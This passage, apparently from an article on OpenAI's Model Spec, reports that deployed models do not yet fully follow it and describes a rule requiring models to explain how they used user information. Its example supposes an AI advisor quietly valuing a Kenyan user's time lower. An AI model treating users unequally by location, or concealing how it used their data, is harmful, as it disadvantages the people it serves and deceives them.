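These documents describe what developers intend, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Users can easily test one of the new rules, under which a model should answer fully and accurately when they ask how it used information about them. An advisor that starts from a lower value of time because a user lives in Kenya would have to tell the user so when asked.
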